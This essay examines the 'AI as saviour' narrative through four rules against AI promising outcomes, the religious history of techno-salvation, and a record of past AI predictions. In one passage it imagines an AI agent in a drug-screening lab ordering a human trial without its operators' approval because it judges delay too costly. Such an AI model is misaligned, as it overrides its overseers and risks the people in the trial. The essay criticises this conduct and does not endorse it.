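# AI as Saviour, and the View That an AI System Should Guarantee No Outcome

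## The saviour idea and the non-messianic stance defined

The saviour narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is the story that AI will rescue humanity from its most serious problems, usually disease, poverty and climate change. The opposing view, the non-messianic stance, is that an AI system should neither promise outcomes nor act as though humanity's rescue depends on it. The two views need not disagree about what AI will achieve, since someone can expect AI to help cure several cancers and still think that no AI system or AI company should promise it.

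Take a woman with cancer who asks a chatbot whether the treatment her oncologist proposes will cure her. She is invented, but the other half of the case is real. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, released a 42-minute video for prospective investors. In it the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that they "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", a remark that TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quoted with some derision. "AI should promise nothing" sounds like a single verdict on the chatbot and the executive. It is at least four rules:

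- The certainty rule: a system's answers should not present as certain what is uncertain.
- The obligation rule: a system should not take on an obligation to produce a result.
- The rescuer rule: a system should not act as if humanity's rescue depended on it.
- The sponsor rule: developers and governments should not promise results on AI's behalf.

A plain yes to the woman's question breaks the certainty rule, and a plain no can break it as badly. An answer follows the rule if it gives the share of patients at her stage who are free of the disease after five years and explains what might change her own odds. Saying "nothing is certain" also follows the rule, but it treats her poorly because it tells her nothing when her question has a known range of answers.

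A system can keep one rule and break another. If the chatbot gives the woman the correct odds but then promises to see her through to remission, it breaks the obligation rule even though its figures are honest. An AI agent running a drug-screening laboratory might correctly put a compound's chances at one in five, then order a human trial without its operators' approval because it estimates that waiting would cause so many deaths. That agent has overstated nothing and promised no result, but it has broken the rescuer rule. A symptom checker that tells every user their rash is harmless breaks the certainty rule without any aim of saving humanity. The sponsor rule is separate too, because Claude could have given the woman a faultless answer on the same day that Amodei gave investors his.

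### Forecast, promise and guarantee

Whether Amodei broke the sponsor rule depends on whether that sentence was a forecast, a promise or a guarantee. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and a good one includes a probability. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 per cent chance, one dry day does not prove her wrong. To check her accuracy, one collects many such forecasts and sees whether rain fell on about 70 per cent of those days. A promise binds the speaker to do something. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle held that speakers can promise only their own acts, so a friend can promise to drive the woman to hospital but, strictly speaking, cannot promise that her tumour will shrink. A guarantee is an assurance that a result will occur, whatever brings it about, and the guarantor often pays if it does not.

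In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), a New Hampshire court had to distinguish a prediction from a guarantee. A surgeon proposed to graft skin onto a boy's scarred palm. He said the boy would be in hospital for three or four days and, by the family's account, said he would guarantee a perfect hand. The operation went badly. The court treated the remark about the days as a prediction, so the surgeon owed nothing for it even though it proved wrong. But the court held that a jury could find a binding warranty in the remark about the hand.

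By these definitions, Amodei made a forecast. He gave a date, said "I think", and did not commit Anthropic to anything. But he gave no probability, and "I think" can mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was even less definite. When the television programme *60 Minutes* asked him about an end to all disease, he replied, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not," according to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*.

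Press coverage tends to drop hedges of this kind. TechSpot's headline had Amodei "promise" the end of cancer, and NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* called the remark a "Big Promise" in its headline. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quoted the sentence without "I think".

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress might fit into five to ten. As IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* pointed out, this prediction is about the pace of research and gives no date for any cure. Its numbers make it easier to check, and in July 2026 Amodei conceded to the medical news outlet STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year.

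Anthropic had been more careful in the share prospectus it filed two weeks earlier than its chief executive was on video. The company wrote that it believes AI will greatly accelerate medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases, a passage quoted in Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But the company also told investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", a line that the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlights. Lawyers put sentences like that into almost every prospectus, so it is weak evidence of modesty, but it does show that the company could tell a forecast from a guarantee where confusing them might cost it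 money.

Amodei did not break the sponsor rule if it bans only guarantees. If it also bans claims that listeners will predictably hear as promises, he probably did, and he had reason to know it. Kalinic recalls that in August 2026 Amodei had written that "most people think it is deceptive" to say that AI will cure cancer. His wording was softer by 19 November, the day the shares began trading. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports him saying that AI "could compress" a century of progress into a decade, but that clinical trials still take time.

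### The doctor and the builder

The obligation rule draws on a distinction that civil lawyers, especially in France, have used for about a century. An obligation of means requires careful effort, while an obligation of result requires achieving the result itself.

The doctor is the usual example of the former. In the *Mercier* case of 1936, France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care in line with current science, but not a cure. A builder, by contrast, is liable under the French Civil Code for ten years for defects that endanger the solidity of the building, even when the soil caused them. In practice, the difference lies in what each claimant must prove. A patient must show that the doctor was careless, while a homeowner must show only the dangerous defect, and the builder then escapes liability only by proving an outside cause.

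The UNIDROIT Principles, a model code for international contracts, list some factors for deciding which kind of duty a party owes. Besides the wording and the price, they include the degree of risk normally involved in reaching the result and the other party's influence over the performance. These last two help explain why a builder, who chooses the materials and can calculate the loads, is held to a stricter duty than a doctor, who works on a body that nobody designed and whose patient may stop taking the pills.

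By those tests, a chatbot that gives medical advice is like the doctor, but even less able to guarantee a cure because it cannot examine anyone. The obligation rule therefore looks sound for cures, but it is easy to abuse. A doctor who guarantees no cure still owes the patient competent care, yet a company may say "we promise nothing" to suggest that it owes its customers nothing. Software cannot have legal duties, so the duty falls on whoever deploys it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

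The distinction also doesn't settle what the public may demand of a developer. Anthropic told investors that it works to reduce the catastrophic risks of advanced AI but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. This is an obligation of means, which requires effort but not success. French law requires more than effort when a house is built on bad soil, and a critic could reasonably ask for more from an AI developer too, since a developer can refuse to guarantee a benefit and still answer for harm.

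### Guarantees that are in order

A literal ban on all guarantees would be absurd. A pocket calculator guarantees its answer of 391 for 17 × 23, and putting "probably" in front of the number would only make the device worse. Mathematicians get a stronger guarantee from proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can check every step. Unless the checker or the hardware is faulty, a proof that passes establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms, though not that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

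Guarantees like these are narrow, and it matters what they leave out. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved its core correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah ran large numbers of random test programs through a range of C compilers and found hundreds of bugs. They found errors in CompCert too, but only in the parts the proof didn't cover.

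The woman's chatbot can give the same narrow kind of guarantee. If her drug is dosed at 5 milligrams per kilogram and she weighs 62 kilograms, the dose is 310 milligrams, and the system can say so without hedging. It can't guarantee that 5 milligrams per kilogram is right for her, which is a medical judgement, or that the drug will cure her, which depends on a tumour that no calculation covers. A workable version of the stance would let a system guarantee whatever it can check completely, provided it makes clear what it hasn't checked.

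People who talk about ending disease tend to skip from capability (what a system can do in a test) to outcome (what changes in people's lives once somebody uses it). DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which is a very large capability. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that applies AlphaFold to drug discovery and speaks of "solving" disease, had not yet begun testing its cancer drugs in patients when Fortune (2026) described the company in February.

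### Messianic, utopian, salvationist, solutionist

Critics of the saviour narrative use several words for it, often as if they were interchangeable. "Messianic", from the Hebrew for "anointed", is the only one that implies a particular figure whose coming delivers a people. A messianic claim about AI puts a system, or the company that builds it, in that position.

Techno-utopianism is the belief that technical progress can bring about an ideal or near-ideal society. The philosopher Bernard Gendron set out its modern form in 1977 as four claims: a technological revolution is under way, the growth it brings will continue, that growth will end scarcity, and ending scarcity will remove every major social evil. The last claim is the weakest, since plenty of cruelty has nothing to do with scarcity. None of the claims involves a rescuer, and a techno-utopian can simply expect decades of steady improvement.

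Techno-salvationism holds that people are in a condition they cannot otherwise escape, such as death or ecological collapse, and that technology is the way out. It is the more urgent of the two beliefs, because anyone who slows the technology down appears to be blocking the escape. Khan, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers*, use a similar term, "technosaviourism", for the belief that technologies can solve major social problems. Their definition is looser, since it doesn't require an inescapable condition. But they add a point missing from the other definitions, that this belief often comes with a second one, that the people who control the technology know what is best for everybody and should make the big changes themselves, in place of governments.

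Solutionism is Evgeny Morozov's word, from *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), for treating social problems as if engineering could settle them. One of his examples is BinCam, a kitchen bin that photographed people's rubbish and posted the pictures to Facebook to shame them into recycling. A solutionist project can be this small and make no promise of salvation, because the mistake lies in how the engineer describes the problem.

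Alzheimer's disease shows how the four views differ. The solutionist sees the care of a confused and lonely man as a monitoring problem and sells his daughter a sensor. The techno-utopian expects a society in which nobody gets the disease. The techno-salvationist sees old age itself as a trap and AI as the only way out. The messianic claim is that one particular system or company will free the man. Amodei's talk of an "age of miracles" is utopian in this sense, though he made it conditional on doing things right. He was further from the messianic claim on the day of the listing, when he told investors that the moment was "bigger than any one company".

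### A stance without a founding text

The non-messianic stance has no founding text and no recognised school. Technorealism, a movement of the 1990s, sought a position between techno-utopianism and the rejection of technology, but it dealt with how citizens should judge their tools, not with what a tool should say about itself. An online essay against "messianic AI" argues for a different thesis, that good tools do not make people morally better. AI companies' written rules for their models address parts of the matter for practical reasons. The four rules are a reconstruction from sources like these, together with the law of obligations and older arguments in religion and philosophy. An objection to one rule may therefore leave the others unaffected, and someone who accepts the certainty rule is not committed to the rest.

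The rules also require different kinds of evidence. Historical studies can trace how people came to attach hopes of salvation to machines, and may explain why an "age of miracles" sounds familiar. They cannot show that Amodei is wrong, because a forecast with religious origins may still come true. The record of earlier predictions is more relevant to that question because it gives some idea of how often confident dates for AI have proved correct, though people remember the spectacular misses. Close reading establishes what a speaker committed himself to, including any qualifier such as "I think", and experiments and surveys can test whether an audience notices the qualifier.

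The rescuer rule is mostly a matter for philosophical argument. If a machine really could save millions of lives, it would be harder to decide whether it should act alone, and counting failed predictions can't settle that question. Policy studies are more useful for the sponsor rule because they trace how promises are carried into budgets and laws, where breaking them has consequences. Transcripts and tests of deployed chatbots are the closest to direct evidence of what a chatbot would tell the woman with cancer, but they go out of date quickly because a developer can change a model's behaviour with the next release.

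## Historical studies: salvation through machines from the Middle Ages to the Singularity

Amodei's list of diseases that he expects to disappear soon has a precedent from the 1620s, when the English philosopher Francis Bacon listed things that science might one day achieve, including the "curing of diseases counted incurable". Bacon justified the work on religious grounds, saying that science would restore the dominion over nature that Adam had lost at the Fall. Historians disagree about how much such religious hopes drove Western technology and whether any survive among the people who build AI.

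### Recovering what Adam lost

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had been trying for a thousand years to recover humanity's lost perfection. He meant this literally, writing that modern technology and religion "have evolved together" and that the technological enterprise remains "suffused with religious belief" (quoted in In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*).

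A long review in The New York Review of Books in December 1998 went through Noble's evidence century by century. In the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts could help fallen people regain their likeness to God. In the thirteenth, the Franciscan Roger Bacon combined this idea with the prophecies of Joachim of Fiore, an abbot who had expected a new age, and treated useful inventions as a way to prepare for it. Francis Bacon's English followers saw each conquest of nature as a step towards the millennium, the thousand-year reign of the saints on earth. Noble traced the theme through the Freemasons who helped found engineering schools to the American space programme, where Buzz Aldrin took communion after landing on the moon. He ended with genetic engineering and AI researchers who hoped to copy their minds into machines.

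The early part of this history is better supported than the later part, because the writers themselves state a religious aim. Lynn White proposed in the 1960s that Christianity had shaped Europe's relationship to technology, but George Ovitt studied the Middle Ages closely and found good reason to qualify White's claims, as The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012) recounts. The dates are also a difficulty, because the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new glass-making techniques all came before Joachim, as Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* points out.

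Noble's modern evidence is much weaker. He admitted that most researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life "were professed agnostics or atheists", but held that many technologists have a religious compulsion that is "largely unconscious" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting “The Religion of Technology”*, 2012). It is hard to see what evidence could count against an unconscious motive. He also treated metaphors as evidence of belief. When a founder of the Human Genome Project spoke of a "grail", Noble took the word as a sign of medieval Christianity. The New York Review of Books remarked that, by the same method, the names Mercury, Saturn and Apollo would prove that NASA was devoted to the ancient gods. The reviewer also counted five meanings of "religion of technology" in the book. One was simply the wish to make life easier, which would count anyone who improved a practical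 device as a believer.

The same review drew a distinction that Noble had missed. A person who expects the Last Judgment next year has little reason to build a better mill, while someone who expects a thousand years of earthly perfection may have a reason to. Only the second belief could plausibly encourage invention, and it was the less common of the two. Noble therefore shows that some inventors understood their work as a path to salvation, but not that this is why the West invented so much. His own earlier books had credited the US Air Force and corporations.

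### American plans for paradise

Howard Segal's *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985) examines 25 Americans who published technological utopias between 1883 and 1933, and its account doesn't depend on a hidden theology. The best known is Edward Bellamy, whose novel *Looking Backward* (1888) follows a Bostonian who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in a prosperous, orderly year 2000. Another, King Camp Gillette, later famous for his razor, wanted to house most of the country in one giant city powered by Niagara Falls.

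According to Segal, these writers thought existing trends were already leading to utopia. They took to an extreme a belief many of their compatriots held, that progress is simply technological progress. Their books are good evidence of what they themselves expected but weaker evidence of what other people expected, though Bellamy's readers were keen enough to found clubs to promote his programme.

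An earlier American utopian, John Adolphus Etzler, opened an 1833 book by promising to show how to create a paradise within ten years. This was a promise he could keep, in Searle's sense, because he promised only to show the means. Etzler expected wind, waves and sunlight to do the labour, while Bellamy expected a well-organised workforce to do it. Both men were techno-utopians but not messianic, because neither scheme put a machine in charge of rescuing people.

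### Teilhard's planetary mind

The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, came closer to imagining a messianic machine. Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* describes how Teilhard came to see all cosmic history as a rise towards more powerful forms of intelligence. He believed that faster and denser communication was turning the earth's surface into a kind of brain, whether or not anyone intended it. He thought this mind could outlast the death of the sun if it first left human flesh behind.

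In Teilhard's account, intelligence is saved but human beings are not. He wrote that the next stage required "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind", and he compared its arrival to a tumour that grows out of humanity and takes its place. His account is a reason to ask who is saved in any saviour narrative.

Moynihan, a historian of ideas, traces the thought to an old ambiguity. The Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is closely related to *telos*, "end", and Christian writers long disagreed about whether to hurry towards a perfection that might also be their end. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching it too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit tried to reach it at once by rejecting moral rules. Moynihan sees the same division today between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to make it safe first. The resemblance is striking,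 but people divide in much the same way over other projects, such as new motorways, so it does not prove that the modern division descends from the religious one.

### What Moravec and Kurzweil share with the Book of Revelation

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the fullest comparison between AI forecasts and religious texts. He focuses mainly on Hans Moravec, a roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both expected computing power to grow exponentially until machine intelligence quickly surpassed human intelligence, an event known as the Singularity. (I. J. Good had written of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.) People would then "upload" their minds by copying them into machines, and live on as software.

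*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) gives four features that these forecasts share with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. The fifth feature in the table, certainty, comes from *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
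| A divided world | Good against evil, heaven against earth | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The faithful suffer while evil rules | Human minds learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A world of computation that spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | Glorified bodies that live for ever | Uploaded minds that live for ever |
| Certainty | God has ordained the outcome | Evolution and technical progress make it inevitable |

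Moravec and Kurzweil both expected future minds to simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals, a counterpart to the resurrection of the dead.

Geraci has better evidence for the twentieth century than Noble had. Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, so Geraci doesn't have to guess at an unconscious motive. Geraci also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for his book *Apocalyptic AI*. He reports some evidence that fits his argument poorly. Kevin Warwick, an engineer he places in the same group as Kurzweil, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Geraci also notes in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity* that most ancient believers objected to sinful bodies, not to bodies in general.

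His causal claim is harder to accept. He calls the belief in uploading "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", but the fear of death would make immortality attractive even to people who had never read the Bible. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* proposes a more recent origin in the spiritual experiments and counterculture of postwar California, which were at least close to the engineers. The pattern also covers only part of the saviour narrative. Amodei's remark about cancer involves no uploading and no contempt for the body, and a person could fully believe it without expecting to escape death.

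### Beyond Western Christianity

The Frailest Thing's *Long Silence* observes that most studies of religion and technology deal with Europe and North America, so "religion" in them amounts to Christianity. Geraci is a partial exception because he compares the United States with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in a tree, a rock or a manufactured object. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton built for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though in his Buddhism everything does. He denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious.

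In these examples, a machine can be holy without rescuing anyone. But the examples are ceremonies and quotations, which don't show how many Japanese engineers think this way. Christian hopes can also hardly explain Japanese inventions or Soviet spaceflight, which is a problem for Noble's argument.

Work on other traditions is growing slowly. Geraci has since written a book comparing India with the United States. The Immanent Frame's forum includes pieces by Anna Su on AI as a deity or "superintelligent bodhisattva" and by Ishtiaque Ahmed on Hindu and Muslim content moderators in Bangladesh. The moderators' concerns are closer to working conditions than to salvation. Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci for leaving race and colonialism out of the history, an objection that Geraci and Robinson call powerful.

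### Two refusals from inside computing

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the hope that machines would take over humanity's hardest decisions. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His book, named partly after the clay servant of Jewish legend, describes a type he called the gadget worshipper, who admires machines because they are fast and never argue. The gadget worshipper also wants to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device that seems objective but that he cannot fully understand.

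Wiener also worried that machines carry out instructions literally. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. A machine set to win a war game would likewise pursue victory even if its own side perished, unless its definition of victory included survival. People usually correct their wishes as they go along, but they cannot do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take control.

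So he did not want machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, or to spare people the work of figuring out what they want. In medicine he would let a machine pick out signs for the doctor but not complete the diagnosis alone, because he thought that allowing this would sooner or later cause "many deaths". Some of his technical reasons are out of date. He thought computers were nearly incapable of handling vague ideas, which modern chatbots do routinely. His point about purposes does not depend on that limit, since a more capable machine can pursue a badly stated wish more thoroughly.

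Wiener also asked who would have to make the decisions if a promised cure arrived, whereas most criticism of the saviour narrative assumes that it won't. At a dinner with doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, he heard the company discuss a cure for old age. He took the idea seriously and found it terrifying. If doctors could prolong any life indefinitely, almost every death would follow from somebody's decision not to prolong a life, and patients might see their doctor as both saviour and "ultimate executioner".

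Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a simple program that could imitate a psychotherapist. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that computers lack compassion and wisdom and so should never make important decisions, though he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence that a computer might in principle attain.

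Weizenbaum's leading example was psychotherapy. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, reviewed the book and could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one must ask what harm the cure does. He feared that patients of a machine would learn to regard themselves as objects. McCarthy's case was stronger in one respect, because this fear is a prediction about patients and Weizenbaum offered it as a belief, without data. Weizenbaum's objection also rules out more than the non-messianic stance does. In his view, a chatbot should not act as therapist to the woman who has cancer even if it keeps all four rules.

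Weizenbaum's earlier article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), is closer to the stance. In it, he complained that enthusiasts were already presenting computer simulation as a way to solve all of humanity's problems. He wrote that the public had little to judge by except the field's own "propaganda", amplified by the press, and that each computer professional therefore had a duty "to be modest in his claims". This duty is close to the sponsor rule and predates Amodei's video by 54 years. He also warned of systems so complicated that nobody would answer for "what the machine says", which is roughly the position Air Canada tried to take about its chatbot.

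### What a religious origin proves

After the Second World War, two German philosophers argued over whether a modern idea's religious roots count against it, and Moynihan applies their argument to faith in AI. Karl Löwith held in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is secularised eschatology. Christians had expected history to end in redemption, and on his account modern people kept the expectation but dropped God. If he was right, the idea of progress is borrowed, and its defenders have no right to present it as the product of reason.

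Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had its own source. The apocalypse did not come, and people could see their knowledge and inventions accumulating. But Christianity had taught Europeans to ask where history as a whole was heading, and they kept asking after they lost confidence in the Christian answer. Thinkers then used progress to answer the question, stretching a reasonable idea about improving knowledge into a theory of history's final goal.

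Blumenberg's account suits the AI case better than Löwith's. Kurzweil took the growth of computing power from engineers' measurements, not from the Book of Revelation, but his forecast of the whole universe "waking up" goes beyond that evidence. Blumenberg's account lets a reader accept the measurements and doubt the prophecy, whereas Löwith's argument would require rejecting both.

Thelot (2026), for example, draws the stronger inference in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot finds six stages in both religious prophecy and warnings about AI: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trial, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes from this likeness that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". But most of these stages also fit the history of the ozone layer. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans were destroying it, scientists reported a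 hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed a treaty that has put the layer on course to recover. The warning was correct, and a policymaker who dismissed it because it resembled a biblical prophecy would have made a bad mistake. Moynihan adds that extinction differs from apocalypse in the respect that matters most to believers, because extinction ends the moral order of the universe that an apocalypse would complete.

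Hopeful prophecies can also come true. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history, though he did not say when. His prediction, which is worded much like Amodei's, had come true by 1980, when the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated.

Wiener also argued in religious terms, drawing his case against gadget worship from simony, sorcery and the golem. If a religious form made a belief false, both his view and Kurzweil's promise would be false. But they can hardly both be wrong about whether people should hand their hardest decisions to machines.

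A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. It gives the latest apocalyptic vision low odds because no such vision has yet come true, as Geraci points out in *Engineering Prophecies*. But Geraci also notes that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to actual technical achievements, which is at least more promising than a vision in the night. The odds therefore depend on whether we group their forecasts with prophecies or with other forecasts about technology, and their resemblance to religious visions cannot settle that.

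A claim's resemblance to older promises of salvation is a reason to check certain parts of it more carefully. People who badly want to live for ever are poor judges of whether they will. Moynihan, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, thinks ideas about humanity's ultimate fate are especially easy to overstretch, and suspects he did so himself at the end of his book on extinction. He is wary of the belief that a well-designed AI could bring history to a perfect and final state, because anyone who thinks such a state is close will be tempted to lock it in without debate. The same caution applies to Hassabis's hopes for medicine, which most resemble the older promises in their scope (the end of all disease) and their timing (within a decade or so).

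## The record of predictions: what was promised for AI and what followed

Forecasts with deadlines are almost as old as artificial intelligence research. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, published four predictions for the next ten years. The table compares those four with what happened and adds some later claims. Two of the later claims underestimated computers. They came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and from Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of its day.

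| Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion, if the rules let it compete | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1968 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will write music that critics value | 1968 | Missed; later computer music divides critics |
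| Simon and Newell, 1958: most theories in psychology will be programs or descriptions of programs | 1968 | Most still are not |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | They still cannot |
| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that can beat anyone at chess will not be only a chess program | None | Deep Blue did nothing but play chess |
| MD Anderson Cancer Center, 2013: IBM's Watson will serve its "mission to eradicate cancer" | None | The centre spent $62 million and dropped the project before using it to treat patients |
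| Coulom, 2014: a program may beat the best Go players in ten years | 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI helps with some scans; hospitals still want more radiologists |

Simon and Newell correctly predicted what computers would do in chess, but it happened 29 years later than they said. How late they were on the theorem depends on what counts as "important". The Robbins conjecture interested few people outside algebra, so a strict judge might not consider the prediction fulfilled until 2026, 58 years late.

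In the early 1970s the body that funded British science asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. He reported in 1973 that no part of the field had yet had the impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion". In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks ten moves ahead, counting both sides, faces nearly three quadrillion sequences. The funders then cut their support for AI at most universities. Lighthill was fair about the past, but the explosion was less of a barrier than it seemed. Deep Blue's designers partly overcame it by using special chips and discarding hopeless lines early, and AlphaGo's designers by using neural networks that learned which moves were worth examining.

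The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that experts do not work by following rules. A chess master sees which moves matter because of long practice, and nobody can write that know-how down as instructions. This was a good criticism of the programs that most AI researchers were then writing. But Dreyfus had also been scathing about how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. Modern systems learn from examples rather than from written rules, so his point about rules has little bearing on them. His further claim, that expertise needs a living body, has held up less well, at least for desk work.

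Watson failed because it could not do the work MD Anderson was paying for. It had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by retrieving facts quickly, but recommending a cancer treatment required interpreting doctors' notes and incomplete records. In 2018 STAT reported that IBM's own documents described "unsafe and incorrect" advice from a version of Watson trained partly on invented patients.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was closer to the truth about capability, because software learned to spot some conditions about as well as radiologists. But he had also said people should stop training radiologists, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly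 and been wrong about the timing, but not the direction.

### Forecasts that were too low

Professional forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. They expected a score of about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but the best system reached 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

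AI models have quickly improved on tests that researchers designed to be hard. When Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, came out in early 2025, no model reached 10 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44 per cent in February 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve, the best models scored below 10 per cent in March 2025, and the same Gemini model scored 77 per cent eleven months later. But the research group FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology questions, so a higher score on those questions does not always mean better scientific knowledge.

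Open problems in mathematics avoid that difficulty because they have no answer key that could leak or contain errors. AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and in September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. De Toffoli and Duede list both results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, although they deny that an unintelligible proof counts as a proof. Between September and late November, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

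### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for numbers *s* greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, except for the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers.

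The zeros matter because they control how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628 primes below one million. There are 78,498, so the formula is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point cannot exceed about 550, and that for larger numbers it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

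Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied many of the key steps. In the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge called the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a similar theorem about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with repetition, so if it vanishes 50 times at every point, there can be at most 20 points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing 50 times. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to a million, the chain would have on the order of a thousand links.

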